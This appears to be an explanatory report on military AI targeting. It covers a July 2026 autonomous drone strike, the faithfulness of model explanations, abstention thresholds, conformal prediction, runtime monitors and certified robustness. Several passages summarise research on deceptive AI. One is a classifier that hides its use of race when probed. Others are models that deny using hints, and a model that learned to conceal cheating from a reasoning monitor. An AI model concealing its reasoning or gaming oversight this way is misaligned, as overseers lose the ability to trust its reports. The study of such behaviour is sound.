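Ukrainian investigators had no access to the attacker's records after the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 6, 2026. A small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station but hit the wall of a neighbouring building, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

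Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out why the experts in the New York Times investigation concluded that the drone, a Molniya, had chosen its own target:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside the drones.
- One minicomputer was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, along with code that showed what kinds of target the system had learned to recognise.

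These findings differ in strength. A missing antenna alone proves little, because a drone without one could follow a pre-programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita points out. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. But the module is a cheap civilian computer, so its presence shows only what the drone could have done. The code is the best evidence, because experts said it covered propane tanks.

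It is less clear which drone the code came from. Meduza attributes it to the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider refers to minicomputers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode, and their article doesn't show the wreckage of the fatal one. If the code came from another drone, the conclusion depends on both having carried the same software. That is plausible for mass-produced drones in one campaign, but Russia was still experimenting and may have changed the software between flights. Rzeczpospolita reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the strike the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed. The Insider reports her comment without that condition.

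Even code from the right drone would supply only part of a decision record. It could show what the model was able to recognise, but none of these accounts mentions a saved label, score or final camera frame. The claim that the drone chose the propane tanks is therefore inferred from its code and path. If the drone identified the tanks correctly but then failed to steer around the wall of a building, both its choice of target and its poor navigation contributed to the deaths.

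The minicomputer also can't show who ordered the attack or whether anyone considered that customers would be at the station. A prosecutor would need Russian records or witnesses for that. Future investigators may learn even less from the next module, because Russia can easily encrypt it.

### Saliency maps

A complete record shows what a model produced but not why, so some tools add an explanation. An explanation is *faithful* if it gives the factors that actually produced the output. A plausible explanation may not be faithful, and a reader usually can't tell whether it is.

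For image classifiers, a common explanation is a *saliency map*, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of making these maps by gradually replacing a trained model's learned numbers with random ones. A faithful map should have changed completely as the model lost what it had learned. Maps from some methods, including Grad-CAM, did change, but those from guided backpropagation, another popular method, stayed much the same through most of the process. They mainly traced the edges of objects, which would look convincing to an analyst regardless of what the model had used.

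Passing this test is a minimum requirement. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) warn in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that explanations of object detectors depend heavily on the model, its training data and where it is used, and often get worse when the data shifts. They work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry, but their article is an opinion piece without measurements. If they are right, the maps will be least reliable in new terrain or against new camouflage, where mistaken strikes are also more likely.

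A supplier could even deceive a reviewer. LIME and SHAP, two of the methods that Temel compares with TRACE, explain a model by altering its input many times and observing the output. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that used race to decide real cases but switched to a harmless rule when it detected these altered inputs. The explanations then pointed to the harmless rule.

An experiment on the saved model is better evidence than a map. If the map for the tanker highlights the warehouse, investigators can paint the warehouse out of the original picture and run the model again. If the launcher score then falls from 0.81 to 0.30, the warehouse evidently contributed to the label, and anyone with the same files can check the result. The investigators should try several edits, because a bad edit might change the score for unrelated reasons.

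### Reasons given afterwards

When asked, a language model can give a reason for any recommendation, but that reason may have little to do with how the model reached the recommendation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

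William Walden's *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) found that models denied relying on hints in a prompt that had affected their answers, even when they were asked directly and were allowed to use the hints. An investigator who asks a model whether the old database entry influenced its recommendation should therefore give little weight to a "no".

People are also unreliable at explaining their own choices. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had not chosen. Most participants didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred it. But an inquiry can question an officer under oath, compare the answers with those of colleagues and punish a lie, and it has no comparable means of getting the truth from a model.

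The legal justifications that Claude reportedly drafts in Maven may have the same weakness. If the software writes them after ranking the targets, they do not record why a target ranked highly.

### A model's written reasoning

Reasoning models at least write out their working before they make a recommendation. Researchers test whether this working is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

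In early tests, language models' explanations usually left out what had influenced their answers. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased their prompts, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the correct answer was always "A". Only 1 of the 426 explanations they reviewed mentioned the bias. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Explanations that left out the hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so length is not evidence that an explanation is honest.

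Some newer models do better. Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights, which acknowledged the hint at rates from about 40 to 90 percent. In a keyword count, the hint appeared in roughly 88 percent of the models' working but only 29 percent of their final answers, so a commander who reads only the answer would miss most of these admissions. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Young scored the same responses in three ways and got overall rates between 70 and 83 percent.

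In targeting, the hint could be the database entry that calls the warehouse a military depot. Suppose investigators see a 50 percent chance that this entry drove the recommendation, but the model's reasoning discusses only the shape of the vehicle. If the reasoning mentions such influences in 25 percent of the cases where they are real, and never mentions one that isn't, the omission lowers the probability only to 43 percent. If the rate were 90 percent, the omission would lower it to 9 percent. The reasoning is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has measured this rate for that model on that kind of task, and no such figure for a military system seems to be public.

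Written reasoning is probably more informative when a task is difficult. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to solve a long problem. The evaluator METR found in 2025 that when a hint took substantial reasoning to use, models nearly always wrote that reasoning out. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion the same year. A model planning an air campaign might therefore leave a fairly good record of its reasoning. But repeating an old database label, the kind of error that led to the destruction of the school in Minab, requires no written steps.

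Training can also make the reasoning less useful as evidence. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intent. Similarly, if an army rewarded a model for reasoning that looked lawful, the model might learn to produce such reasoning while choosing the same targets. Some vendors also supply only a summary of the reasoning, so investigators would have to check whether the summary is faithful too.

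### What an inquiry can use

An inquiry can admit a system's explanation even though it may be unfaithful. Under the Rome Statute, judges at the International Criminal Court can weigh how much an item of evidence proves against the harm it may do to a fair trial. An item can be strong evidence on one point and nearly worthless on another.

| Item | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
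| Original inputs, with hashes held elsewhere | What data the system had, and when | Whether the data was true |
| Saved output and copy of the screen | What the officer could see | Why the model produced the output |
| Repeatable tests on the saved model | Which changes to the input alter the output | What the officer noticed |
| Saliency map or written reasoning from the time | Possible causes to test | The actual cause, without such tests |
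| Rationale that someone requested after the strike | What the model answers when asked | Why it recommended the target |

An unfaithful explanation can still be important evidence if an officer read it before the strike. Suppose the model's text mentioned play markings beside a building and the officer approved the attack anyway. The text would help prove what the officer knew, even if the markings had no effect on the recommendation. If the text instead gave a convincing but false reason to attack, it might help clear the officer and direct attention to whoever fielded the tool. The record should therefore include the exact wording shown on the screen and whether the officer opened it.

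## Systems that hold back when they are uncertain

A decision record is useful only after a strike. The driver of the water tanker needed a model that gave no label and passed the picture to an analyst. Engineers call this *abstention*, and it requires a good estimate of the system's uncertainty and a limit that somebody has set on how much is acceptable.

### Noise and ignorance

A classifier can be uncertain because the data are noisy, which is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. If dust hides the features that distinguish a launcher from a tanker, more training pictures won't reveal them, and the remedy is a clearer picture of the vehicle. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A model that never trained on striped trucks has no good basis for labeling one, even in a sharp picture. A second photograph of the same truck would help very little, but an analyst or new training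 data might help.

A single confidence score doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from noisy data or from a model's lack of knowledge, so engineers often train several models and compare their answers. Suppose four models each give one vehicle a 50 percent chance of being a launcher, while for another vehicle two models give 95 percent and two give 5 percent. The average is 50 percent in both cases, which is one bit of uncertainty as measured by entropy. For the first vehicle, each model's own uncertainty is one bit, so all of the uncertainty looks like noise. For the second, each model's own uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, and the other 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the models, which suggests that they lack knowledge. However, models trained on the same pictures can share a gap in knowledge, and then they will all give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

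### Measuring calibration

A stated probability is useful for setting a limit only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given at 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

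ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

In this invented example, a model labels 1,000 vehicles in familiar terrain and 1,000 in new terrain.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right in familiar terrain | Right in new terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 93% | 60% |
| 70% | 400 | 71% | 45% |
| ECE | | 1.6 points | 31 points |

The model is as confident in the new terrain as it was before, so nothing on the operator's screen would reveal the change.

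A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If 5 percent of vehicles are launchers, a model that gives every vehicle a 5 percent chance of being one has an ECE of zero but never finds a launcher. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), is 0.048, where lower is better. A model that gives every launcher 80 percent and every other vehicle 5 percent has a much better Brier score of 0.004, although its ECE is about 6 points. ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers, and it is unreliable for small test sets (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*).

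Researchers trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, including medical scans and ordinary photographs, and tested them on pictures from different places, populations or equipment. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were better calibrated under these shifts than models trained from scratch, and combining three models helped further. For a single model, adding a few pictures of unrelated textures when adjusting its confidence also helped. But improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data, so an army may have to choose which conditions to favour.

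Severe shifts cause much larger errors. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), uncorrected models trained on photographs had an ECE above 55 points on sketches, and a new correction often brought it below 15. The remaining error is still far too large for a system that is supposed to act only when it is 99 percent sure. Checking that a system meets that level also takes a lot of data, because a tester needs about 300 answers without a single error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent.

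### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a correct action is worth B, a wrong one costs C, and doing nothing is worth zero. If p is the probability of being right, acting has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive only when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a wrong strike does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, then C = 99B and the threshold is 99 ÷ 100, or 0.99. The rule is a version of one that C. K. Chow worked out for pattern recognition, in research that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces back to 1957.

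Holding back may also cause harm. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Chow's 1970 work with including an explicit penalty for rejecting a case. For a strike, the main harm is the damage a real launcher does if it escapes. If someone estimates that damage as M, the threshold falls to C ÷ (B + C + M). With M = 25B it is 0.79. The tanker scored 0.81 as a launcher, so a system with the first threshold would have held back, while one using this estimate of M would have recommended the attack and put the driver's life at risk.

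The formula also assumes that p is calibrated. If p is 0.99 but the model is right only 90 percent of the time, each action loses 9B on average.

*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines *coverage* as the share of cases in which a system answers and *risk* as its error rate in those cases. A system that abstains gives up coverage to reduce risk. If the model in the table answers only at 95 percent confidence, its coverage is 60 percent in both familiar and new terrain, but its risk rises from 7 percent in familiar terrain to 40 percent in new terrain.

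### Whether the law allows a threshold

A lawyer could object that the duty to spare civilians can't be traded against the benefits of correct strikes. Setting C = 99B implies that 99 correct strikes make up for one wrong one, and nothing in the law of armed conflict allows that exchange. The formula also accepts weaker evidence for more valuable targets. If B becomes ten times larger and C stays the same, the threshold drops from 0.99 to 0.91. Additional Protocol I's presumption of civilian status has no exception for valuable targets.

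One reply is that a threshold can implement a legal standard without setting it. Lawyers and commanders would decide how often the system may mistake a civilian object for a military one, and engineers would find a threshold that meets the limit. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) gives a mathematical method that keeps the error rate for each class below a prescribed level and abstains as rarely as possible within those limits. Because each class has its own limit, nobody has to specify how many missed launchers would be as bad as one civilian death.

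This answers the part of the objection about exchange, but someone still has to choose the number, and no treaty specifies one. The number is also easy to misread, because the share of flagged buildings that are civilian depends on the base rate. A system that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 civilian buildings and finds 95 percent of military ones would meet a strict limit. But in a town where 2 of 1,000 buildings are military, about a third of the buildings it flags would be civilian.

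A threshold therefore seems defensible as a minimum score below which the system may not nominate a target. It is much harder to defend as permission to attack every target that scores above it, because an attacker must still take feasible precautions in each case, however high the score.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids relying on the model's stated probabilities. It produces a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. For a 90 percent guarantee, an engineer could proceed as follows:

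1. Collect 99 labelled pictures that the model has not trained on.
2. Score each picture as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, so that a high score means a bad miss.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th lowest. Suppose it is 0.88.
4. For each new picture, keep every label that would score 0.88 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.12.

In the invented record of the tanker strike, the model gave "launcher" 0.81, "tanker" 0.14 and "other" 0.05. The set would be {launcher, tanker}, so a system that nominates targets only when the set contains one label would have referred the picture to an analyst.

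The guarantee is:

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the accepted error rate, 0.1 in the example. The guarantee holds if the new picture and the calibration pictures are *exchangeable*, meaning that the 100 pictures were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new picture's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee doesn't require a good model, but a poor one produces larger sets.

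The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it is an average over all pictures, as Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*. If launchers are 5 percent of vehicles, the sets could contain the true label for only 10 percent of launchers and still reach 90 percent overall. Calibrating each class separately fixes this, but the guarantee still doesn't apply specifically to the cases in which the system acts. Among 1,000 vehicles it permits about 100 misses, and if the system gives a single label for 400 of them, all 100 misses could be in that group. A stricter guarantee also needs more calibration pictures, at least 99 for 99 percent and 999 for 99.9 percent, and an army may not have that many pictures of an enemy's launchers.

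### How an enemy breaks the guarantee

If an enemy puts netting over every launcher, the new pictures differ systematically from the calibration pictures. The true label then tends to get a low probability and a high score, so the ranks are no longer equally likely and the 90 percent guarantee no longer applies. If "decoy" isn't on the list of labels, the set can never contain the right answer for a decoy. An enemy can also undermine the guarantee by poisoning the data, according to *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025).

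One repair is to enlarge the set. The engineer assumes that the enemy can change a picture by up to a fixed amount and keeps every label that could have qualified before the change. The guarantee then holds for any change within that limit, but the sets can become too large to be useful. Massena and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, allowing only a very small change to each picture. An older method returned all 1,000 labels every time, so its sets always included the correct label but ruled nothing out. Their own method, which uses networks whose output can change only slightly when the input does, returned 111 labels on average and took 0.012 seconds per picture instead of 7.9. A targeting system that abstained whenever the set had more than one label would still abstain on almost every picture. Massena and colleagues also offer a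 way to keep the ordinary small sets and calculate how far their coverage could fall under attack, which may be more practical.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead calibrate on pictures they have attacked themselves. With a target of 90 percent, this kept coverage between 88 and 92 percent over a range of attack strengths. Calibrating on stronger attacks moves that range of strengths upwards. But they show that nobody can hit the target exactly without knowing how strong the enemy's attack will be, and that a weaker attack than expected leads to unnecessarily large prediction sets.

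Both repairs assume small numerical changes to an image. Netting, paint and plywood change the image far more, so the repairs offer little protection against the countermeasures armies meet most often.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also check whether a picture resembles its training data. Researchers disagree about what should count as unfamiliar. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some count only objects of a new class, while others also count familiar objects in a new style or setting, such as a striped truck.

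*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector on radar images of vehicles. The researchers, several of them from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained classifiers on simulated images with added noise. The detector compares the classifier's internal numerical representation of each new image with those of the training images and measures the distance to the nearest one. It flags the new image if that distance is greater than the corresponding distance for 99 percent of the training images.

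The detector flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise as unfamiliar, but it was much less useful for images of vehicles. One classifier labelled 98 percent of the clean simulated images correctly, but the detector flagged 66 percent of them as unfamiliar. Of the real radar images that the detector accepted as familiar, 24 percent were misclassified.

On those 1,345 real images, abstaining on every flagged image would have avoided 194 of the classifier's 417 errors but also discarded 212 correct answers. That is some help, but Rainey and colleagues conclude that such detection is not a good proxy for accuracy. The classifiers were small and the detector was only one of many, so another combination might do better.

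An enemy can exploit a detector like this in two ways. A good decoy looks like the launchers in the training data, so the detector doesn't abstain on it. If stripes make the detector abstain, the enemy can also paint them on its trucks to keep the detector from identifying them. Referring all the pictures of striped trucks to analysts would preserve some accuracy but use up the time they need for other targets.

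### Acting now or looking again

A system that abstains can still recommend another look at the target. The standard mathematical model for choosing whether to act or look again is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the true situation, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, is hidden. The planner keeps a probability for each possibility, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected value, including the value of what it may learn.

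For example, suppose the vehicle has a 90 percent chance of being a launcher and the threshold is 0.99. Attacking now has an expected value of 0.9B − 0.1 × 99B = −9B. A second sensor flags 95 percent of launchers and 5 percent of other vehicles, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If it flags the vehicle, the probability rises to 99.4 percent and an attack is worthwhile. If it doesn't, the planner holds back. The expected value of looking first is:

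0.9 × 0.95 × B − 0.1 × 0.05 × 99B = 0.36B

The look is worth taking if its drawbacks are smaller than that value. If the vehicle has a 20 percent chance of leaving in the meantime, the value falls to 0.29B, which is still far better than attacking at once. If the probability starts at 81 percent, as with the tanker, a positive second look would raise it to only 98.8 percent, so the planner would need a third look.

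The choice of sensor also matters. Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, studied vehicles that share what they see and found that a majority vote doesn't necessarily improve reliability. They recommend giving priority to the vehicles with the best view. With a majority vote, three distant drones could outvote the one close enough to see the tanker's hose.

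### Planning against several possible enemies

The calculations above assume that the planner knows the sensor's error rates, but an enemy may have changed them. A *robust* planner instead considers several models of the enemy and picks the action whose worst outcome across those models is least bad. This can make it too cautious, because the worst case may be one that the evidence has already made very unlikely.

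Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, tried to reduce that caution as evidence accumulates. In their simulation, an unarmed surveillance drone moves among 12 locations, each with one of three hidden types of threat, and chooses among four ways of sensing. The drone tries to collect information without exposing itself to enemy sensors. The value of a situation to the drone is:

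value = max over actions [ min over plausible threats ( immediate reward + discounted future value ) ]

After each observation, the drone updates the probability of every threat type at that location. It drops types that become very unlikely and settles on one type once that type is probable enough. Choi and Li compared this adaptive planner with one that always acts on its best guess and one that never drops a threat type. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps.

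| Planner | Information gathered | Exposures | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| Best guess | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Fixed worst case | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |

The best-guess planner collected slightly more information than the adaptive planner but exposed the drone six times as often. The adaptive planner was also safer than the most cautious one, a fixed worst-case planner that always used the sensing method that was least bad against an unknown threat. The adaptive planner instead learned which method was safest at each location. Its advantage over the worst-case planner shrank in a second, longer experiment where the threats were harder to tell apart, with an average of 77 exposures compared with 88.

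The planner's worst-case estimate is a reliable lower limit on expected performance only while the true threat is among the types the planner still considers. An enemy with a new radar tactic could be outside that set from the start. Choi and Li's simulated threats also keep to one type and don't respond to the drone. A real enemy could imitate a harmless type until the drone settled on it, then switch. The drone never restores a type it has dropped, so it would go on planning for the wrong threat. A planner meant for combat would need some way to revise its set of types when observations stop fitting them.

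### A simple controller over a complex one

Abstention can fail when the model's uncertainty estimate is wrong. Runtime assurance adds a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. In an aircraft, a complex controller, perhaps a neural network, normally handles the flying. If a monitor detects that the aircraft is approaching the edge of a safe region, it switches control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. *GURU* (2026) lists flight control and spacecraft among the uses of this approach. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents it as a practical complement to testing when engineers can't verify the whole learned system.

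The monitor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to succeed. Suppose a drone must stay out of a zone around a hospital. The drone flies at 30 metres per second and needs 200 metres to turn. The monitor takes a second to react, so it must switch at least 230 metres from the zone. If the drone's position estimate could be off by 70 metres, that distance becomes 300 metres.

Engineers who fix this boundary in advance must allow for the worst wind and speed, which makes the system overcautious. Calculating it in flight is more precise but uses scarce computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) presents a method that does most of the calculation beforehand and adjusts the boundary during operation. In tests on a simpler driving task, the adjustment took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds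 at most, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

A monitor can enforce limits on area, altitude, time and number of shots, which are worth having on any autonomous weapon. It can't easily enforce distinction between military and civilian targets, because no simple, verified test establishes whether a vehicle is a launcher or a tanker. That is why the designers used a neural network. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most existing work protects the vehicle itself, for example from collisions. A drone with only that kind of protection could stay within its safe region and still attack the wrong target.

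The monitor can also fail together with the system it supervises. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that engineers must analyse shared sensors, power and processors, and show that the monitor detects hazards in time and that the fallback stays safe. If an enemy spoofs the only GPS receiver, both controllers and the monitor will calculate that the drone is a safe distance from the hospital when it is flying over the building.

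### When the link is lost

Runtime assurance needs a safe fallback. A self-driving car can usually pull over, but a weapon that has lost contact with its operator has no equally safe option.

| Fallback | Main danger |
|---|---|
| Continue to the target that a person chose | Civilians may arrive, and nobody can call off the attack |
| Search for a new target | Jamming has turned the drone into a fully autonomous weapon |
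| Circle until the link returns | The fuel runs out or the enemy shoots the drone down |
| Fly home | False navigation signals may misdirect it, or the enemy may follow it |
| Crash in a preset area | The area may no longer be empty, and the enemy may recover the computer |

If drones always cancel an attack when they lose the link, an enemy can stop them all with a jammer. Armies therefore have a strong reason to let drones continue, as some drones in Ukraine already do. Continuing is easiest to defend when an operator has confirmed a particular target, the drone still has it in view and impact is seconds away. Ukraine's interceptors, which chase an incoming aircraft that a person has picked, come close to this case. Continuing is much harder to defend when the drone would have to find the target again after ten minutes, because the target and the people around it may have moved. Before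 launch, a commander could set a time limit after which the drone must abort, and a simple monitor could enforce it.

Waiting is most dangerous in air defence. Suppose failing to stop a real missile is three times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, and the other values stay as before. With C = 99B and M = 297B, the threshold is 99 ÷ 397, or about 0.25. Under the formula, firing would then be the better choice even if the object were only about 25 percent likely to be a missile. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 faced a similar choice.

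A better classifier would help in such cases, and so would anything that makes waiting less dangerous or mistakes less likely. Shelters for the crew and a second battery that can fire later both reduce M, which raises the threshold. Working identification signals and agreed flight corridors for friendly aircraft give the crew better evidence before they have to decide. An army has to arrange these in advance, because software can't supply them once the link is down and something is approaching.

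## Testing and proving robustness against an adversary

An army can choose sensible thresholds and fallbacks only if it knows how often a system fails. Testers usually estimate this by running many trials and counting the failures. If n independent trials produce no failures, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because a system that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n trials, and this chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one fails.

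The trials have to be independent. Frames from one drone flight share the same weather, terrain and vehicles, so 3,000 frames from 30 flights may be closer to 30 trials. Thirty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use, which an enemy can deliberately change. Suppose a classifier always misses a launcher when a tarpaulin hangs over it at a certain angle, which happens by chance in 1 of 10,000 pictures. A test with 3,000 pictures has a 74 percent chance of containing no such picture. The tester would then report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which is true of the test conditions. But an enemy who discovers the angle can hang every tarpaulin that way, and the classifier will miss every launcher. More trials of the same kind would mostly measure how often the fault occurs by chance, which no longer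 matters once an enemy can cause it at will.

### Adversarial training

Developers can search for such faults before the enemy does. In *adversarial training*, software finds small changes to the training pictures that cause the model to make mistakes, then trains the model on the altered pictures with their correct labels. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter called it the most successful defence until then among those supported by experiments rather than proofs.

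Adversarial training makes models less accurate on ordinary pictures. In a 2018 experiment on small photographs, Aleksander Madry and colleagues let an attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5 to 45.8 percent, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2 to 87.3 percent. One explanation is that a model normally relies partly on faint patterns that are useful but easy to alter, and adversarial training teaches it to ignore them. If every error mattered equally, adversarial training would be worthwhile only if the enemy attacked more than about 16 percent of the pictures. An army whose enemy relies on netting and plywood rather than altered pixels might lose accuracy and gain little protection.

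A model that survives the attacks its developers tried may still fail against a stronger attack. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and broke six completely and a seventh partly. According to Cohen and colleagues, one can usually say of such a defence only that a specific attack failed to break it.

Researchers therefore also try to prove that no attack of a defined kind can succeed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both accuracy under a strong attack and *certified accuracy*, the share of pictures that the model labels correctly and for which software can prove that no permitted change to the picture will alter the label. The model's robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under the worst permitted input, is at most the first figure and at least the second, so a buyer who sees only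 the first doesn't know how low robust accuracy could be.

### Randomised smoothing

The best-known proof for large image classifiers uses *randomised smoothing*. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and asks the classifier to label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that this answer can't change as long as the total change to the picture is smaller than a certified radius:

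R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- R is the certified radius. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, so a larger σ means noisier copies.
- p_A is a lower bound on the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label.
- p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other label.
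- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels at least 90 percent of the copies "launcher" and at most 10 percent "tanker". The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts its noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, a change of 0.32 would lower the share labelled "launcher" from 90 to 74 percent, and a change of 0.64 would lower it to 50 percent, at which point another label could replace it.

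Within a radius of 0.64, an enemy can change one pixel by 163 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 5 levels each. Real paint changes far more. If stripes altered a tenth of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a standard test picture by 100 levels each, the total change would be about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius.

The software can't calculate p_A exactly, so it estimates a bound from a sample of copies, much as a tester uses the 3/n rule. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used 10,000 copies and required 99.9 percent confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the bound on p_A is only about 99.93 percent, which limits the radius to about 1.6 when σ is 0.5. More noise raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Sun and colleagues tried to reduce this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each picture. The table shows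 certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019, best noise level for each radius | Newer classifier, σ fixed at 0.5 | Noise chosen for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 48.0% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 17.0% |

Choosing the noise for each picture slightly lowers accuracy at small radii but gives some protection at larger ones. At a radius of 2.0, the best method in the comparison certified only about a quarter of the pictures, so progress against larger changes has been slow.

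*LipNeXt* (2026) raises two objections to smoothing. Smoothing's guarantee is only probabilistic, with a small chance (typically below 0.1 percent) of certifying a picture wrongly, and it needs thousands or tens of thousands of model runs per picture. The first objection seems minor for targeting, where other uncertainties are much larger. The second is more serious, because certifying one small photograph took Sun and colleagues 14 to 23 seconds on a fast graphics card. But developers can certify test pictures before deployment, and labelling a picture without a certificate takes only about 100 runs.

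More importantly, a certified label can still be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that small changes to the picture won't change the label. A good plywood launcher looks like a real one, so the classifier may label it "launcher" with a large certified radius. The certificate also doesn't cover false reports or spoofed positions, which aren't small changes to a picture. As with conformal prediction, the mathematics is sound, but its assumptions exclude most of what enemies do.

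### Certified defences against patches

Patch defences assume an attack closer to what an enemy could do. The enemy may change every pixel inside one small square, anywhere in the picture, but nothing outside it. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, makes copies of the picture and masks a different part of each, so that at least one mask hides the patch wherever it is. If the copies get different labels, the software adds a second mask to each copy with a minority label, trying the mask in each position in turn. To be accepted, a wrong label would have to stay the same wherever the second mask goes, but in one of those positions the mask hides the patch and restores the correct label.

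This reasoning holds if the classifier gives the correct label to the original picture under every pair of masks, which the developer can check in advance. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser achieved 83.9 percent ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1 percent certified accuracy against a patch covering 2 percent of the picture.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report 75.5 percent for the same patch size with a single round of masking, the highest of the recent figures for recovering the correct label. The figure deserves caution, though. Their masks cover every possible patch exactly six times, and if the masked copies get different labels, the software picks a label that appears exactly six times. An enemy might be able to make a wrong label appear six times too. The paper proves that the masks cover the patch, but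 that doesn't seem to rule this out.

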